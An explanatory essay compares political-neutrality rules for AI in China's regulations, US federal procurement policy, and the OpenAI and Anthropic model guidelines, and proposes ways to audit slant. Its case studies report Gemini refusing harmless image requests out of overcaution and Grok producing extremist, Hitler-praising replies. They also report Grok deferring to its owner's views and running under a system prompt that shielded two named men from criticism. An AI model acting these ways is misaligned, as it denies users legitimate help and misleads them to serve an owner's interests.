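China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and democracy. They must not let their services produce content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, or that damages the country's image. The April 2023 draft also required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could have guaranteed. The final version only requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

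A developer training a model to uphold "core socialist values" must decide which answers violate them. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China set a test for this in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks, eight of them violations of socialist values. Providers must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and show that 90 percent of the answers contain none of the risks.

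That threshold is looser than it sounds. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of the eight political risks, or 400 of the 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would then include about 200 political questions, and a model that failed half of them could still pass if it answered everything else acceptably:

(1,000 − 100) ÷ 1,000 = 90%

In a separate test of refusals, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it ought to answer. The second set must include questions on China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by training a model to refuse all political questions. The model has to answer questions about how China is governed without harming the national image. This probably pushes answers towards the official account more than a simple ban on the subject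 would.

Under the standard, providers should improve accuracy by bringing answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". A true answer that most people reject could therefore count as an error. A government that controls the press also has considerable influence over which views are mainstream.

The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard considers it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Alibaba, DeepSeek and 01.AI were among the organisations that helped draft the standard.

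### American rules on "woke AI"

President Trump's order of July 2025 covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, allows agencies to buy only models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for these judgments or can easily find out about them.

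Because of the word "intentionally", the order does not cover slant that entered through web text or a reward model without anyone choosing it. Its exception for judgments that users can find out about is also broad, because vendors can comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Read literally, the order would allow an agency to buy a model with a socialist system prompt if the vendor disclosed it.

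Trump evidently meant something narrower. DEI is the only dogma the order names, and its definition covers concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The think tank Brookings asked what being free of such dogmas would mean in practice. If an official at a housing agency asked why black Americans own fewer homes than white Americans, a truthful answer would have to mention the decades in which lenders and the government refused to support mortgages in black neighbourhoods. Readers would disagree about whether that was history or the concept of systemic racism.

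In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, told them how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality rule but leaves out "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was made and tested, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the rules. They may also ask about system prompts and content filters, or for the results of bias tests, such as matched prompts on political topics. Other optional questions cover whether any of the training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to satisfy another government. Chinese regulators are also wary of foreign influence, and require developers who use foreign training data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic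 data.

Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The criticism is fair, because a vendor that chooses its own political questions can avoid the ones its model handles badly. Agencies could reduce this problem by writing some of the questions themselves.

By late 2026 the order and OMB's guidance were still in force, but the wording used in contracts had changed. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard clause for AI contracts. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the drafts, partly over the "unbiased AI principles", as Will reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). GSA then removed most mentions of those principles and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to have their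 models prioritize accuracy and objectivity, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that GSA still has to go through formal rulemaking.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal with "Hallelujah" and said it reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was. But GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend them at any time. Such tests could catch unintended slant, which the original order does not cover. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that people could interpret "ideological content" very differently.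 She worried that officials might use the phrase to reject vendors whose content they disliked.

The Pentagon kept closer to the original wording. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo in which the Pentagon calls compliance with the White House's directives mandatory and supplies sample contract language for enforcing the principles. A company selling the same chatbot to two departments may therefore have to meet different written standards.

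### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes its rules for models in the Model Spec, which ranks instructions. Some rules bind everyone, while others are defaults that a developer or user can change. The April 2025 version uses political debate to explain why defaults are necessary, since a model has to stay neutral while helping people explore ideas (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should not steer users with an agenda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes the Spec's statement that refusing to discuss a subject is "itself a form of agenda".

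Under the Spec, models should describe the significant views on a contested question fairly and give more attention to those with better evidence. The exception is clear violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery and genocide, which models should condemn outright. OpenAI therefore makes some moral judgments for its users, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company wants to limit them. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

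The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people of all political views. By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, make the best case for most viewpoints if asked, and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, as with the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people won't like it. A business that builds on Claude can change some of these defaults, for example to build a debate practice tool.

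The two companies' rules would usually produce similar answers, but the answers could differ on rent caps. A model following OpenAI's rule might give more space to the effect on housing supply, because economists have studied it a good deal. A model following Anthropic's might treat the question mainly as a disagreement about values and give tenants' security equal space. Neither document settles how much of the dispute is about evidence, so the people who write the example answers and grade the replies have to decide.

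Changes to such documents can be hard to interpret. OpenAI once removed a reference to "politically unbiased" models from a separate policy document, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*. A spokesperson said the company was streamlining the text and that the Model Spec still emphasised objectivity. That may be true, and deleting the phrase doesn't retrain a model.

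### Google's images of people

Image generators trained on pictures from the web tended to show mostly white men when people asked for, say, a chief executive. When Google let users of its Gemini chatbot create images of people in February 2024, it tried to avoid this by tuning the system to show a range of ethnicities. Within three weeks, users were posting its pictures of black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943. Others found that it would not generate images of white people.

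Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president in charge, wrote that the tuning had failed to account for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people. He added that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. In late August the company began restoring the feature for paying users, with a newer image model.

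Trump's order uses this case, without naming Google, as its main example of what had gone wrong. It describes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders "because it was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". Raghavan's account and the order both describe a deliberate effort to produce variety, but they differ over whether Google accepted inaccuracy to get it. Nothing Google published suggests that anyone there wanted to falsify history. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, Google tried to correct a preexisting bias in the pictures and introduced a technical one, because it pursued a reasonable aim with a procedure that ignored what the user had asked for.

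The case is unusually good evidence about causes because the company itself connected the output to a design decision. The mechanism is less clear, since "tuning" could mean further training of the model or a program that added words such as "diverse" to users' requests without telling them.

### Grok's instructions

Changes to the instructions for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused several incidents in 2025. In February, users read the reasoning that Grok displayed before answering and found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without approval and that the company had removed it.

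On 14 May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X posts on unrelated subjects, including baseball. Musk had often complained about the treatment of white South Africans. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" early on the 14th, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this violated its policies. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

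In June Musk complained that Grok was parroting the established media. xAI changed Grok's prompt in July, and outsiders could see the change because the company had kept its promise to publish the prompt. The new prompt included an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction, and later apologised.

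Many people blamed the line about political incorrectness, but xAI said the cause was an update to the code around the model, which had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who were politically correct, and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then gave extremist replies to extremists. xAI said it had identified the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions. This is the right way to test the causal claim, but xAI published no results that would let others check its conclusion.

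The model's training must also have mattered. An instruction to match somebody's tone can produce antisemitic replies only if the model has learned how antisemites write and its post-training doesn't stop it from writing that way.

In the same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on disputes such as the one between Israel and the Palestinians. This looked like an order from Musk. According to xAI, however, the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that xAI had made it, and so had looked up what the company or Musk might think. xAI then told Grok to rely on its own analysis instead. If the explanation is right, a model can adopt its owner's politics without anyone writing a rule that tells it to, which makes intention hard to infer from a model's behavior.

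xAI blamed its staff in February and May, and old code in July. Outsiders can't verify any of these accounts, and a company has an obvious interest in describing a slant as an accident. The published prompt is better evidence of intention, because xAI wrote it before anything had gone wrong.

### Who chooses the midpoint

Critics could argue from these rules that any model built to be neutral is a political design like any other, because somebody has to decide where the middle lies. Fisher and colleagues' argument that full neutrality is impossible leads to a similar conclusion, and the documents show where such decisions are made.

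One decision is which country's parties mark the ends of the scale. Suppose researchers rate support for public housing from 0 to 10. With invented numbers, the main American parties might stand at 2 and 6, and the main Austrian parties at 5 and 9:

American midpoint: (2 + 6) ÷ 2 = 4

Austrian midpoint: (5 + 9) ÷ 2 = 7

An answer at 4 is perfectly balanced in Washington, but in Vienna it is less favourable to public housing than either party there. A company that sells one model in both places can adjust the answer to the user's country, but then it tells people different things about the same policy depending on where they live.

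Whoever writes the rules also has to decide which questions count as settled. OpenAI and Anthropic both exempt clear facts from balance, which is sensible, since few people want a chatbot to be neutral about whether the earth is round. The decision is harder when experts largely agree but the parties don't, as with the human causes of climate change. Fully accepting the science on such a question disappoints one party's supporters, but it would be misrepresented if the model called the question open. Whether a moral question counts as settled can also change over time. For example, a model built in 1850 to balance the views of respectable Americans would have presented both sides on slavery.

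The Chinese and American rules strengthen the argument, because both governments call for accuracy while naming the ideas they want to keep out. Trump called his standard neutral and Beijing openly requires socialist values, but officials in both countries help decide what counts as a bad answer. American officials have much less power to do so, because the American order applies only to government purchases.

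### What can still be checked

Some departures from neutrality are still worse than others. The instruction xAI removed in February 2025 was wrong because it protected two named people from criticism and nobody else. A reviewer could have found this fault without locating the political centre, by replacing the names with those of two Democrats and asking whether xAI would still have approved the line.

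The same method works on answers. Trump's order mentions a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied when users asked for the same thing for other races. Testers can detect this difference by comparing two requests that differ in one word, without deciding what the ideal picture would be. Anthropic's test of paired requests and the matched prompts in OMB's guidance use this approach. Someone still has to choose the pairs, but developers can publish them and critics can add their own.

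Checking for equal treatment has limits. If one side of a dispute has much better evidence, equally confident essays for both sides would mislead the reader. Paired tests also can't detect options that both answers leave out, such as public housing. A checker could catch some of these omissions by listing the main policies governments have tried and counting how often each appears in the answers.

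The impossibility argument therefore succeeds against a company that calls its model neutral without qualification. It is much weaker against one that states which questions it treats as contested, which countries' politics it tested, and how large a difference between matched answers it will accept. People can reject such a standard on political grounds and still agree on whether the model meets it.

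### How often a rule changes an answer

A published rule doesn't show how a model behaves. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had other models judge the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent. GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation, but OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions.

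These scores measure how well answers fit a rule, not how much the rule changed them. If a model would have presented varied opinions 75 percent of the time without the rule and does so 79 percent of the time with it, the rule accounts for only four percentage points. Usually only the developer could measure that effect, by training the model both with and without the rule.

Chinese models show that a rule can be a poor predictor of a model's answers. Bladon and Bent studied models that Alibaba and 01.AI released after the 2023 Measures took effect, yet in English only Alibaba's chat model favoured China. The Measures may have affected other answers more, since they don't specify which side a model should take when two countries clash.

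The public incidents are a poor sample for a different reason. People noticed Gemini's soldiers because a single picture was enough to show that something was wrong, and they noticed Grok's outbursts because it replies in public on X. Most people talk to chatbots in private, and most slants would be less obvious. Suppose a new instruction raised the share of answers favouring rent caps from 50 to 55 percent. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of answers that an auditor would need from each version to have about a four-in-five chance of detecting the change:

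16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 1,600

A tenant who asks about rent caps once or twice could never notice such a change, nor could a journalist with a few dozen screenshots. Companies have enough conversations to find it if they look, but nobody outside would know if they found it and left it in place.
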